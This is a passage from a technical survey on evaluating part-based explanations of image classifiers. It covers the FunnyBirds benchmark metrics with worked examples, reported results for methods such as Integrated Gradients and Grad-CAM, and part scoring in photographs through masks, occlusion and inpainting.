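**Controlled synthetic data check (CSDC).** Since the designers know every species, they also know which groups of parts are enough to identify one. A network with nearly perfect accuracy must be using at least one of these sufficient groups. CSDC measures how much of a sufficient group the explanation includes, taking the group that it covers best:

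$$\mathrm{CSDC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_i \frac{|P_n \cap S_{n,i}|}{|S_{n,i}|}$$

Here $P_n$ is the important set for image $n$, and $S_{n,1}, S_{n,2}, \dots$ are the sufficient groups for its species. Suppose the beak and tail together are enough to identify a goldfinch, and so are the wings, eyes and feet together. An important set of wings, beak and tail covers all of the first group, so it scores 1. An important set of only wings and beak covers half of the first group and a third of the second, so it scores 0.5.

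The check leaves out misclassified images, for which the network may not have used a sufficient group. Even for the remaining images, it doesn't show which group the network used. If the network relied on the beak and tail while the explanation listed the wings, eyes and feet, CSDC would be 1 even though the explanation was wrong about every part.

**Preservation check (PC) and deletion check (DC).** These two protocols do test the network's own behaviour. For PC, the evaluator removes every part outside P and checks that the prediction stays the same. For DC, the evaluator removes the parts in P and checks that the prediction changes:

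$$\mathrm{PC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f(x_n^{\text{only }P}) = f(x_n)\big], \qquad \mathrm{DC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f(x_n^{\text{without }P}) \neq f(x_n)\big]$$

In these formulas, $f$ is the predicted species, and a bracketed statement equals 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The goldfinch passes PC if the network still recognises it from only its wings, beak and tail, and passes DC if the network no longer recognises it from only its eyes and feet.

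**Distractibility (D).** To penalise explanations that list too many parts, the evaluator removes each bird part and each background object in turn, and calls it unimportant if the logit falls by less than 5%. If $U_n$ is the set of unimportant things in image $n$, then

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|P_n \cap U_n|}{|U_n|}$$

The completeness score gives D as much weight as the other three protocols combined:

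$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathrm{CSDC} + \mathrm{PC} + \mathrm{DC}}{3} + D\right)$$

The background determines whether D is a strong enough penalty. Suppose an image has eight unimportant things, the bird's eyes and seven background objects. An explanation that always listed all five bird parts would include only one of the eight, so D would be 0.875. Its CSDC and PC would be 1, and its DC would be about 0.98, because a network given an image with no bird parts could identify the right one of 50 species only by chance. Its completeness would be 0.93, although it merely separated the bird from the background. An evaluator should therefore calculate what "all five parts" scores on the test images before judging a completeness of 0.9 to be good.

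Another weakness of the 5% rule is that it depends on the absolute size of the logits. Adding 10 to all of a network's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But if this raises a logit from 10 to 20, a drop of 0.6 goes from 6% of the logit to 3%, and the same part no longer counts as important. Comparing D between networks is therefore riskier than comparing it between explanation methods for the same network.

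### Correctness: are the parts in the right order?

The single deletion score (SD) doesn't need a threshold, because it only compares the order of the part importances with the order of the logit drops:

$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\big(\mathrm{PI}_n,\, \Delta_n\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{PI}_n$ holds the five part importances for image $n$, $\Delta_n$ holds the five logit drops, and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. The halves in the formula rescale $\rho$ to run from 0 to 1.

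With $n$ parts and no ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a part's two ranks. For five parts, this simplifies to $1 - \sum d^2/20$.

Take the goldfinch heatmap from the previous section again, but with a different classifier, whose logit falls by 3.0 without the beak, 2.2 without the tail, 1.5 without the wings, 0.9 without the feet and 0.4 without the eyes:

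| Part | Logit drop | Rank by drop | Rank by summed attribution | $d^2$ | Rank by mean attribution | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3.0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tail | 2.2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Wings | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Feet | 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Eyes | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | | | | 6 | | 18 |

Summing the attributions in each part gives a correlation of 1 − 6/20 = 0.70 and an SD of 0.85. Averaging them gives a correlation of 1 − 18/20 = 0.10 and an SD of 0.55. On this image, averaging does worse than ranking the parts by area alone, which is the ranking a uniform heatmap would produce if its values were summed and would give a correlation of 0.30 and an SD of 0.65.

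The total of $d^2$ is always even, so the correlation for one image can only change in steps of 0.1, and SD in steps of 0.05. High values are also fairly common by chance, since 14 of the 120 possible orders of five parts have a correlation of 0.70 or more with the correct order. A single image is therefore weak evidence, but 500 images are enough to rule out pure chance, because random ordering would usually score between 0.48 and 0.52.

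SD ignores the size of the logit drops. Swapping the tail and the wings lowers it by the same amount whether their drops are 2.2 and 1.5 or 2.20 and 2.19. This matters most when a network depends on very few parts. Suppose a network uses only the beak, and removing any other part changes the logit by a tiny, meaningless amount. Heatmaps that rank the beak first and order the other four parts at random would have an average SD of 0.75, even though they identify the only part the network uses. Evaluators should publish the typical logit drops along with SD, so that readers can tell whether the differences between the lower ranks are meaningful.

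### Contrastivity: does the heatmap change with the class?

A heatmap for "goldfinch" and one for "canary" should differ, even on the same image. Target sensitivity (TS) tests this with two species, A and B, that each share exactly two parts with the bird shown, but not the same two. If the bird has the beak and tail of species A and the wings and feet of species B, the heatmap for A should give more importance to the beak and tail, and the heatmap for B should give more to the wings and feet.

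Let $a_n(c)$ be the total importance that the heatmap for class $c$ gives to the two parts shared with A, and $b_n(c)$ the total for the two parts shared with B. Then

$$\mathrm{TS} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[a_n(A) > b_n(A)\big] + \big[a_n(B) < b_n(B)\big]$$

If the heatmap for A puts 30 units on the beak and tail and 12 on the wings and feet, it passes. If the heatmap for B puts 20 on the beak and tail and 15 on the wings and feet, it fails, and the image scores 0.5. The evaluator includes only images for which removing A's parts lowers the logit for A more than removing B's parts does, and removing B's parts lowers the logit for B more than removing A's parts does.

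Barring ties, a method that produces the same heatmap for every class passes exactly one of the two comparisons, so its TS is 0.5. The correctness score is SD, and the contrastivity score is TS. The overall score is the average of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

Hesse and colleagues took these three properties from a longer list by Nauta and colleagues. They left out continuity, which requires similar images to have similar explanations, but suggest that others could add it by comparing part importances before and after a slight change of viewpoint. They also left out compactness because they doubt that software can measure how large an explanation seems to a person.

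### What the 2023 tests found

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Twelve of them cover four methods that produce heatmaps for any of three standard networks:

| Method | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, ViT-B/16 | SD, VGG16 | SD, ResNet-50 | SD, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
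| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Another six combinations are LIME, whose SD and TS the team entered as zero, and Integrated Gradients with absolute values, each on all three networks. The remaining six use methods made for a particular kind of network:

| Method | Completeness | SD | TS | Overall |
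|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | entered as 0 | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet, before the code correction | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet, which adds up the evidence from small patches of the image, had the highest overall score. Hesse and colleagues suggest that its structure suits heatmaps because it processes different areas of the image more independently than other networks. If so, its score is due as much to a simpler network as to a better explanation method. A B-cos network aligns its weights with the input during training, and an X-DNN has no bias terms (the constants that networks normally add in each layer). Two of the methods are for vision transformers such as ViT-B/16. Chefer LRP passes relevance back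 through the network, and Rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers.

Rollout's overall score is misleadingly low because the team counted its TS as zero. They did not compute TS for Rollout because it can't produce a separate heatmap for each class. The formula would give 0.5 to a heatmap that ignores the class, which would raise Rollout's overall score from 0.52 to 0.69. ProtoPNet would also reach about 0.69 with the corrected code.

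Integrated Gradients was the best of the methods that work with any network, with an average overall score of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for Grad-CAM and 0.72 for RISE. Its advantage comes entirely from completeness and contrastivity. On SD alone, RISE averages 0.69, Grad-CAM 0.67 and Integrated Gradients 0.64. The overall score is therefore a poor reason to choose Integrated Gradients for finding which part most affected a network's output. However, RISE and Grad-CAM may not actually order the parts better, because their coarse heatmaps favour large parts and the results include no baseline that ranks parts by area alone.

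The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. RISE clearly beats Input×Gradient on VGG16 and ViT-B/16 but falls slightly behind it on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues conclude that new methods need testing on several networks.

Correctness was the common weakness. An SD score corresponds to an average correlation of 2 × SD − 1, so the 0.59 that Integrated Gradients scored on ResNet-50 means a correlation of only 0.18. The highest SD among the 24 combinations, 0.79 for RISE on ViT-B/16, corresponds to 0.58. Input×Gradient on the same network has a correlation of 0.02, about what a random order would give.

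TS is a useful comparison for SD because chance is 0.5 on both. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on TS, far above its SD scores. Part of the gap arises because SD is a harder task. TS requires only a choice between two pairs of parts, on images where the network clearly distinguishes them, while SD requires the full order of five parts, including those with hardly any effect. Hesse and colleagues consider two possible reasons for the low SD scores, but the scores can't show which is right. Existing methods may be good at finding important areas but bad at showing their relative importance, or a heatmap may be too simple to describe what the network does.

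Small differences in SD mean little. When Hesse and colleagues retrained the networks and repeated the tests with Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, SD changed by up to 0.031. Testing on 2,500 images instead of 500 changed it by up to 0.032, with the largest change for Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50. All four methods in the first table have SDs between 0.54 and 0.59 on ResNet-50, so their order could easily change. The overall scores were steadier when only the test set grew, changing by at most 0.009.

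The team kept the smaller test set because some methods are slow. RISE would need about 50 hours to process 2,500 images on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. The dataset is about 1.6 GB, and Hesse and colleagues provide a separate, smaller code package for people who only want to score a new method. Myana and colleagues used the benchmark in 2026 with the same three types of network. Scoring ProtoPNet properly requires a copy of the code that includes the correction Opłatek and colleagues reported.

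### Checking whether explanations make sense to people

Because the renderer records where every part is, software can also check whether an explanation looks reasonable to a human viewer. Hesse and colleagues call this property coherence. Coherence is a form of plausibility, so a poor result does not prove that the explanation misrepresents the network.

Hesse and colleagues first checked the image patches that ProtoPNet matches to its prototypes. A person would expect it to match a beak with a beak. Of 1,000 matched patches, only 510 touched a part that was also in the prototype, and another 263 touched no part of the bird. Excluding those 263 raises the share of sensible matches to about 69%.

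The count of 510 may still be too high, because some patches covered nearly the whole bird and so share a part with almost any prototype. On the other hand, the check assumes that people see no useful similarity between different parts. Hesse and colleagues admit that this is debatable for real photographs, where a wing and a tail might share a pattern of stripes, but consider it reasonable for their cartoon birds. They add that Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ProtoPNet in a human study.

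The second check examined counterfactual visual explanations, which show what would have to change for the network to see a different species. The method takes two images, one of each species, and swaps small areas of the network's internal feature maps until the prediction changes. The swapped areas are the explanation. Swapping one beak for another makes sense to a viewer, while swapping the area around an eye for the other bird's neck, as happened in one example, does not. For VGG16, the average number of swaps between areas with no part in common was:

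| | Same viewpoint | Different viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Species differing in one part | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Species differing in several parts (about four on average) | 2.75 | 2.62 |

The counts of bad swaps were slightly lower when the viewpoints differed, although one might expect them to be higher. The number of differing parts had a much larger effect. However, these are counts rather than shares of all swaps, and explaining a difference in several parts probably takes more swaps, which leaves more chances for a bad one. The first row is the more damaging result because those birds differed in only one part. One sensible swap would ideally have explained the difference, but the explanations contained more than one bad swap on average.

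### Cartoon birds and real photographs

Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that FunnyBirds does not fully represent natural images. They compare it to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism for control, and argue that the test is useful as long as explanation methods have trouble with these simple images. They also tried real background images and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these distractions and the results hardly changed, so they kept the simpler images. They recommend combining FunnyBirds with tests on photographs.

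A poor score on FunnyBirds is stronger evidence against a method in some cases than in others. If a method can't rank five clearly separate parts that fully determine the class, there is little reason to trust its ranking on a real goldfinch. But a coarse heatmap may score badly because the parts are small, and could do better on close-up photographs. Good scores are also hard to transfer to real images. In FunnyBirds, all the evidence for a species lies in its parts, since the body is neutral and the background is random. A real classifier may also use plumage texture all over the bird, or the thistle underneath it. FunnyBirds can't be used to test how well part scores work in such cases, because its design excludes that kind of evidence.

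Two of these results also held in the same team's later ImageNet study, which used square patches instead of parts. BagNet again scored far higher, with an average correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.25 for the best method that works with any network. Heatmaps were again more accurate for VGG16 than for ResNet-50.

Hesse and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients did best with a black baseline on the synthetic birds but with a baseline of random pixel values on photographs. On FunnyBirds, three of the four methods in the first table have a higher SD on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, but on ImageNet the methods generally scored lower on the transformer. The two studies differ in more than realism, so the synthetic images may not have caused these changes. Still, FunnyBirds results alone are not enough to choose a baseline or a type of network for photographs.

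### Do parts act separately?

The other main objection is that removing parts one at a time ignores how they work together. Hesse and colleagues defend this as a necessary simplification. They add that a heatmap also gives each part a single number, so testing it on combinations of parts would require information it was never meant to contain. In the ImageNet study, they argue that no single level of simplification is correct.

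This is a fair defence of SD as a test of heatmaps, but it doesn't show that the simplification is accurate. Ngo and colleagues found evidence that some networks infer one part of a FunnyBird from another. They trained a network to name the version of each part before naming the species, then tested it on species that combined familiar parts in new ways. It named between 94% and 99% of parts correctly for the species it had trained on, but only 26% of the tails and 72% of the beaks for the new species.

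To find out why, they measured how much one part influences the reading of another. Suppose that birds with a hooked beak usually had a striped tail in training, and that a new species has a hooked beak and a plain tail. The researchers count how often the network calls the tail striped, then grey out the beak and count again. If $\hat{a}_j$ is the network's reading of part $j$, and $\tilde{a}_j(a_i)$ is the version of $j$ that most often accompanied the visible version of part $i$ in training, the influence is

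$$\lambda_{j \leftarrow i} = P\big(\hat{a}_j = \tilde{a}_j(a_i)\big) - P\big(\hat{a}_j = \tilde{a}_j(a_i) \mid i \text{ hidden}\big)$$

Averaged over all pairs of parts, showing the network one part made it about 5.5 percentage points more likely to assign another part the version that usually accompanies the first (an influence of 0.055). In a design that processes each part from its own small crop, the influence was −0.004, practically zero.

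The network's training partly explains this. The network had to name all five parts even when some were missing from the image, which encourages guessing. When Ngo and colleagues trained it only on the visible parts, the influence fell to between 0.034 and 0.045. The classifiers that Hesse and colleagues tested never had to name parts, so they may behave differently.

If they do make such inferences, a logit drop is harder to interpret. Removing the beak would remove its evidence and could also change how the network responds to the tail. The drop would still correctly measure the effect of removing the beak, but not the beak's separate contribution. Removing one part at a time can also miss a part's role completely when another part can provide the same evidence.

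FunnyBirds makes it easy to check for such effects. An evaluator can remove two parts together and compare the drop with the sum of the two separate drops. Each bird has only 32 combinations, so it is also practical to render all of them and calculate an exact Shapley value for every part. This would take 16,000 images for the whole test set.

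## Evaluating by parts in photographs

Software can't re-render a photograph without the bird's beak, as it can a synthetic 3D scene. To score parts in photographs, an evaluator has to identify the beak's pixels and, to remove the beak, invent what was behind it. Scores that only compare the heatmap with part masks don't require removing anything, but they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

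### Where the masks come from

Hand-drawn masks are the most dependable source, but they exist for few classes. According to *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026), annotating parts is difficult and expensive, and most part datasets cover a single domain such as cars or people. Four datasets are the likeliest candidates for testing an object classifier:

| Dataset | Classes | Annotation | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
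| PartImageNet | 158 ImageNet classes, with more animals than vehicles | A mask for each part | Whole groups, such as quadrupeds, share one list of part names |
| PASCAL-Part | 20 everyday classes | A mask for each part | Few classes |
| CUB-200-2011 | 200 kinds of bird | A point for each of 15 parts | No area over which to sum attributions |
| PACO | 75 common objects | A mask for each part | Classes come from LVIS, another dataset, and may not match the classifier's |

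*PartImageNet* (2021) explains that a user can turn "quadruped head" into "dog head" or "Gordon setter head", since the class of each photograph is known. Renaming the part leaves its mask unchanged, so the ears remain part of the head. The team also discarded photographs with hidden parts, awkward viewpoints or more than one suitable object. The remaining images are easier to annotate, but they can't be used to test heatmaps on a half-hidden bird or a flock.

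*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) describes the CUB annotations as keypoints. They are easy to mistake for masks, and *PACO* (2023) lists CUB among datasets for part segmentation. An evaluator can use a point on the beak to check whether a heatmap peaks nearby, but needs an outline to sum the attribution on the beak.

Open-vocabulary segmenters such as VLPart and GroundedSAM take the name of a part as text and return a mask for it, so an evaluator can use them on classes that nobody has annotated. In *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024) consider VLPart promising, but they used hand-drawn masks in their experiments because automatic ones still had shortcomings.

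For ConEx, Elisha and colleagues had a language model propose attributes for each class and used GroundedSAM to find them. They kept concepts that appeared in at least 15% of a class's images and whose masks overlapped the object's mask by at least 20% on average. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet and 348 for CUB, with no masks drawn by hand. The filters catch many segmentation errors, but they also make unexpected evidence harder to discover. A watermark on 10% of the horse photographs would fail the first filter. A more common watermark could still lower the overlap score, because it would add area outside the horse to the concept masks.

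Hinns and Martens list the errors to expect from segmenters: wrong labels, missed objects and the wrong level of detail, such as a mask of the whole dog instead of its ears. They conclude that an expert has to supervise the process. Missed parts are a particular problem for part scores. If the segmenter misses a bird's beak, the attribution on the beak is counted as background, and the beak appears unimportant.

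Segments can also come from the classifier itself. Boubekki and colleagues enlarge the activations of several layers to a common size and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group pixels with similar activations. The method requires no list of parts, and it took about 16 to 27 milliseconds per image with all five extracted layers. The segments follow distinctions that the network makes, which may differ from the ones people make. In a photograph of a person with a car, the person shared a segment with the wheels. None of the ten classes the network had learned was for people.

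When Boubekki and colleagues clustered the activations for all the training images of birds, one cluster contained heads, tails, long feathers and eyes, along with a watermark in one picture. No part name fits this cluster. Clustering is still useful for finding shortcuts such as the watermark, but it is less suitable for comparing networks because each network produces its own segments. The segments can also change between runs because k-means starts from random positions.

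### PQAH: how much of each part is highlighted

Tursun and colleagues' method, PQAH, measures how well a heatmap covers each annotated part. It takes five steps:

1. Rescale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and mark the pixels above 0.5 as highlighted.
2. For each part, calculate recall, the share of the part's pixels that are highlighted.
3. For the whole object, calculate precision, the share of the highlighted pixels that lie on any of its parts.
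4. Combine each part's recall with the object's precision into an F1 score.
5. Score the background in the same way, using the pixels outside the object and the pixels that are not highlighted.

If $H$ is the set of highlighted pixels, $M_p$ the mask of part $p$, and $M$ the union of the part masks, then

$$R_p = \frac{|H \cap M_p|}{|M_p|}, \qquad P = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|}, \qquad F_p = \frac{2PR_p}{P + R_p}$$

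All parts share one precision because the heatmap explains the class "goldfinch" and does not separate the pixels highlighted for the beak from those highlighted for the wing. Attribution that falls on the thistle therefore lowers the score of every highlighted part.

Suppose that a goldfinch covers 10,000 pixels and that the heatmap highlights 8,000 pixels, 6,000 of them on the bird. The precision is 0.75. The last two columns show what two other heatmaps would score, one that fills the bird's outline exactly and one that fills only the head:

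| Part | Area | Highlighted | Recall | F1 | F1, exact outline | F1, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Wings | 2,000 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Body | 6,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Tail | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For the exact outline, $H$ equals $M$. Precision is 10,000 / 10,000 = 1, every part has a recall of 1, and every F1 is 2 × 1 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1. None of these calculations involves the classifier. A program that traces birds without running the classifier would get a perfect score, even if the classifier relied on a watermark. If the classifier used only the head, the faithful heatmap would be the one in the last column, which scores zero on three of the four parts. PQAH therefore measures coverage, which is a form of plausibility, and treats coverage of the whole object as ideal.

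A heatmap that highlights the entire photograph also gets surprisingly high part scores. Its recall is 1 for every part, and its precision is the object's share $a$ of the image, so each part scores $2a/(1+a)$. This is 0.33 if the bird fills a fifth of the photograph and 0.57 if it fills two fifths. Only the background score, which would be zero, shows that the heatmap is useless. An evaluator should calculate this baseline for the test set before interpreting the part scores.

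When a method produces negative attributions, the rescaling in step 1 can highlight pixels that contributed nothing. For example, if a heatmap runs from −6 to 4, a pixel with an attribution of zero moves to 0.6 and counts as highlighted.

Tursun and colleagues applied PQAH to several networks, using Grad-CAM heatmaps that they refined with SESS, a technique that combines heatmaps from several scales. The table gives the quartiles of the part scores on PartImageNet, along with the share of images that each network misclassified:

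| Network | Error | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-base | 18.2% | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.1% | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| ViT-tiny | 27.8% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| VGG-16 | 28.4% | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

On PASCAL-Part, the median was 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for VGG-16. Tursun and colleagues point out that more accurate networks score higher. This could mean that these networks use more of the object, but the heatmaps also differ in resolution. Standard Grad-CAM maps have 7 by 7 cells for ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 for VGG-16, and ResNet-50's larger cells may cover more of an object regardless of what the network uses. The last row may also describe VGG-11, a shallower network, instead of VGG-16, because the paper's link to the VGG-16 weights leads to a VGG-11 file.

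They interpret median F1 scores above 0.56 as a sign that the networks consider more than half of the object's area. The formula doesn't support this, because a precision of 1 and a recall of only 0.44 give an F1 of 0.88 / 1.44 = 0.61, the same as ResNet-50's median. Even a high recall would only show that the heatmap covers most of the object, not that the network considers that area.

They call PQAH a human-perspective metric and warn that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better model, nor a lower score a worse one. The same caveat applies when they use it to compare heatmap methods.

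PQAH may be more useful for finding patterns in a model's heatmaps than for grading the heatmaps. Tursun and colleagues divided the lungs in chest X-rays into six regions by position and scored the heatmaps of a network that detects COVID-19. The heatmaps highlighted the left lung more for COVID-19 and the right lung more for viral pneumonia, although neither disease should depend on the side. After the team retrained the network on images with random patches erased, the heatmaps became more balanced and accuracy rose from 94.97% to 96.03%. Random erasing often helps networks generalise anyway, so the gain doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the errors.

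### Covering parts to test the model

To measure faithfulness, an evaluator has to change the photograph and run the classifier again. *HOLMES* (Dibitonto, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) does this with parts that it detects itself. It starts from a list of a class's parts, such as head, torso, leg and tail for a horse, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart using the features that the original network computes. It then applies Grad-CAM to this part classifier to locate each part in the photograph. Finally, it covers one part at a time with grey and records how far the original network's score for "horse" falls.

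Dibitonto and colleagues tested this on VGG16. On PASCAL-Part, covering one part lowered the class score by 49% on average, and covering the most influential part lowered it by 82%. On 81 ImageNet classes, the figures were 42% and 73%. The average drop for the most influential part ranged from 23% for zebras to 95% for Persian cats. The drop for zebras may be small because the network relies on stripes, which remain visible on the rest of the body when the head is covered, but the experiment didn't test this.

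The drops are hard to interpret because HOLMES always covers the top 17% of pixels in a part's map. In a 224 by 224 image this is about 8,500 pixels, whether the part is a torso or a tail. Covering equal areas prevents large parts from seeming important merely because more of the image is hidden, but the mask for a small part inevitably covers other things. Dibitonto and colleagues report that a mask for the legs may include grass, and that the masks for a horse's legs and hooves can be almost the same. An evaluator could estimate how much of a drop is due to the part by comparing it with the drop from greying out a random area of equal size elsewhere.

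Building the part detectors also takes work. For the ImageNet classes, the team downloaded about 450 pictures for each of 559 parts and kept about 320 per part after removing duplicates and outliers. They restricted the test to medium-sized and large animals and objects because search engines return pictures of whole butterflies for "butterfly head". On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detectors averaged 0.7 with downloaded pictures and 0.9 with crops from PASCAL-Part.

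HOLMES produces explanations, but its procedure can also score a heatmap. The evaluator compares the heatmap's sum over each part with the drop in the class score when that part is removed, as single deletion does on FunnyBirds. Concept insertion and deletion adapt the pixel-level curves. The evaluator divides the photograph into segments, ranks them by the importance the explanation gives to their concepts, and covers or reveals them one after another.

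Elisha and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes, with masks from the Segment Anything Model (SAM). For ResNet-50, ConEx scored 51.2 on insertion and 8.7 on deletion, compared with 48.2 and 9.6 for the next-best method, MCD. Another method, ACE, was at a disadvantage because its ranking used importance scores for the whole class instead of the individual photograph.

Although the test is about concepts, SAM doesn't name its segments, so they need not be parts that people would recognise. If the horizontal axis counts segments instead of pixels, an explanation can also improve its deletion score by ranking large segments first, because the early steps then remove more of the image. Counting pixels or adding a ranking by area as a baseline would guard against this.

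Covering a part can also show whether a part-based explanation gets its evidence from the part at all. Tomczyk and colleagues tested vision transformers that classify an image by adding up evidence from several regions. In a transformer, an operation called self-attention mixes information between patches at every layer, so the values stored for the beak's patches may describe the rest of the bird. If $e_n(x)$ is the evidence credited to region $n$ and $x_{-n}$ is the photograph with that region covered, the retained evidence is

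$$\text{ret.} = \frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{-n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}$$

If a beak has 5.0 units of evidence in a model's explanation, and the same area still has 4.5 after it is covered in grey, the beak retains 0.90 of its evidence. Tomczyk and colleagues report that parts retained 75 to 95% of their evidence in existing models when the mean colour replaced their pixels. They also passed each region's patches through the network on their own, and accuracy on CUB fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop, but retraining the last layers on isolated regions recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

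Their own model encodes each part separately and retained 3%. The importance it assigned to parts also matched the effects of removing them much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with at most 0.34 for its competitors. This is largely because the model's logit is a sum of terms that each depend on one part or one pair of parts. The experiment also shows that reading heatmaps of a transformer's patch values by location can be misleading, since a bright spot on the beak can carry information from the tail.

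### The outline of a missing part

Filling a wing's mask with grey leaves a grey silhouette, which a classifier can still recognise, like the bird-shaped holes described earlier. If the silhouette resembles something else, such as a fin, it may add evidence for another class. Dibitonto and colleagues acknowledge that constant fills in HOLMES introduce new shapes, which slightly bias the prediction towards similarly shaped objects. This form of domain shift affects parts more than square patches because a part's shape is itself informative.

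When a wing is removed, the classifier may still detect a wing from the outline of the hole, which makes the logit drop too small. The hole's sharp edges can also interfere with the classification and make the drop too large. Some parts have more distinctive outlines than others, so these errors can change how the parts rank.

A larger, plainer mask, such as a rectangle around the wing, hides the outline but also covers some of the body. Elisha and colleagues avoid fill colours in convolutional networks when they compute their concept vectors. They pass the mask through the network with the image and keep only activations from visible pixels at each layer, with a little padding at the first layer. A transformer can leave out the covered patches, as in Tomczyk and colleagues' isolation test, but the positions of the missing patches may still reveal a rough outline.

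### Filling the gap with generated content

Inpainting a removed part, for example with leaves where the tail was, avoids leaving a grey silhouette and makes the edited photograph look more like the training images. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends inpainting for this reason in fields where unrealistic images are of little use.

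*Inpainting the Gaps* (Badisa and Channappayya, 2024) applied the idea to named parts by inpainting them in PartImageNet images. It tested explanation methods on vision transformers trained in three ways. Scores were higher and more consistent across the transformers than in the usual perturbation test, and Beyond Intuition and Generic Attribution were the most consistent methods. The consistency is encouraging, but the higher scores don't show that the test has become more accurate, because an error shared by all the edited images would also produce agreement.

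The generator can also introduce errors. If it was trained on photographs of birds, very few of which lack a beak, it may replace a removed beak with a new one. If it replaces a goldfinch's black cap with yellow feathers, it removes evidence for "goldfinch" and adds evidence for "canary". The resulting logit drop reflects both the removed content and what the generator put in its place.

*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the patches that a heatmap ranks highest, with the classifier's second-choice class as the target. The generator handled some fine-grained classes badly, which is a concern for bird species. It also did poorly with scattered single pixels, so the test uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The test repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just added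 another object.

Some newer methods replace the mask with a written instruction to an image editor. *LINE* (2026) does this to check which concepts activate a network's neurons. The editor sometimes left part of the concept in place or changed unrelated features, so people had to inspect the results. It also sometimes changed the image's resolution, which may have lowered the activations by itself. An evaluator who missed this would have attributed the drop to removing the concept.

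Some removals aren't meaningful even when the image editor works perfectly. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) includes examples of a church without its steeple and a beer glass without the beer or the glass. A church without a steeple is still a church, so the drop in its logit is informative about the classifier, but a correct classifier should change its answer once the glass is gone. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), a study of people and vision-language models, a language model lists each object's removable parts and an image editor targets them in turn, from the least to the most drastic change. Such lists could help an evaluator separate minor parts from those the object needs to belong to its class.

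Repeating the evaluation with a second method of filling the removed region shows how much the results depend on the first. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) used a diffusion model to remove whole objects from scenes, then repeated all 1,306 removals with an older type of generator. The main finding held, although the older generator left visible flaws in some images. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) used two simpler fills on FunnyBirds images, the Telea inpainting algorithm and a patch of background texture. It compared part rankings with the effects of both.

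An evaluator could also check a fill more directly on FunnyBirds by inpainting the beak in the original image and comparing the logit drop with the drop for the version rendered without a beak. A fill that gets the order of the parts wrong on these simple birds would be a poor choice for real ones. In photographs, inpainting a beak-sized area of background gives an estimate of how much the editing alone changes the logit.

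### Combining heatmaps across a class

Some patterns appear only across a class, so part scores for single photographs can miss them. Hinns and Martens collect such patterns with Segment Attribution Tables, the method they used in the zebra experiment described earlier. The method averages a photograph's heatmap over each named region, then ranks the regions in a table by the absolute value of their averages. A region that counts strongly against the class can therefore rank as high as one that counts for it.

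Combining the tables for all the photographs requires deciding how to treat regions that the segmenter didn't find in some of them. Relative aggregation averages a region's attribution over only the photographs in which the segmenter found it, while absolute aggregation counts the attribution as zero in the others. Suppose the segmenter finds the tail in 20 of 100 photographs, with an average attribution of 0.010 in those 20, and the eyes in all 100, with an average of 0.004. The tail ranks above the eyes under relative aggregation but below them under absolute aggregation, which lowers its average to 0.002.

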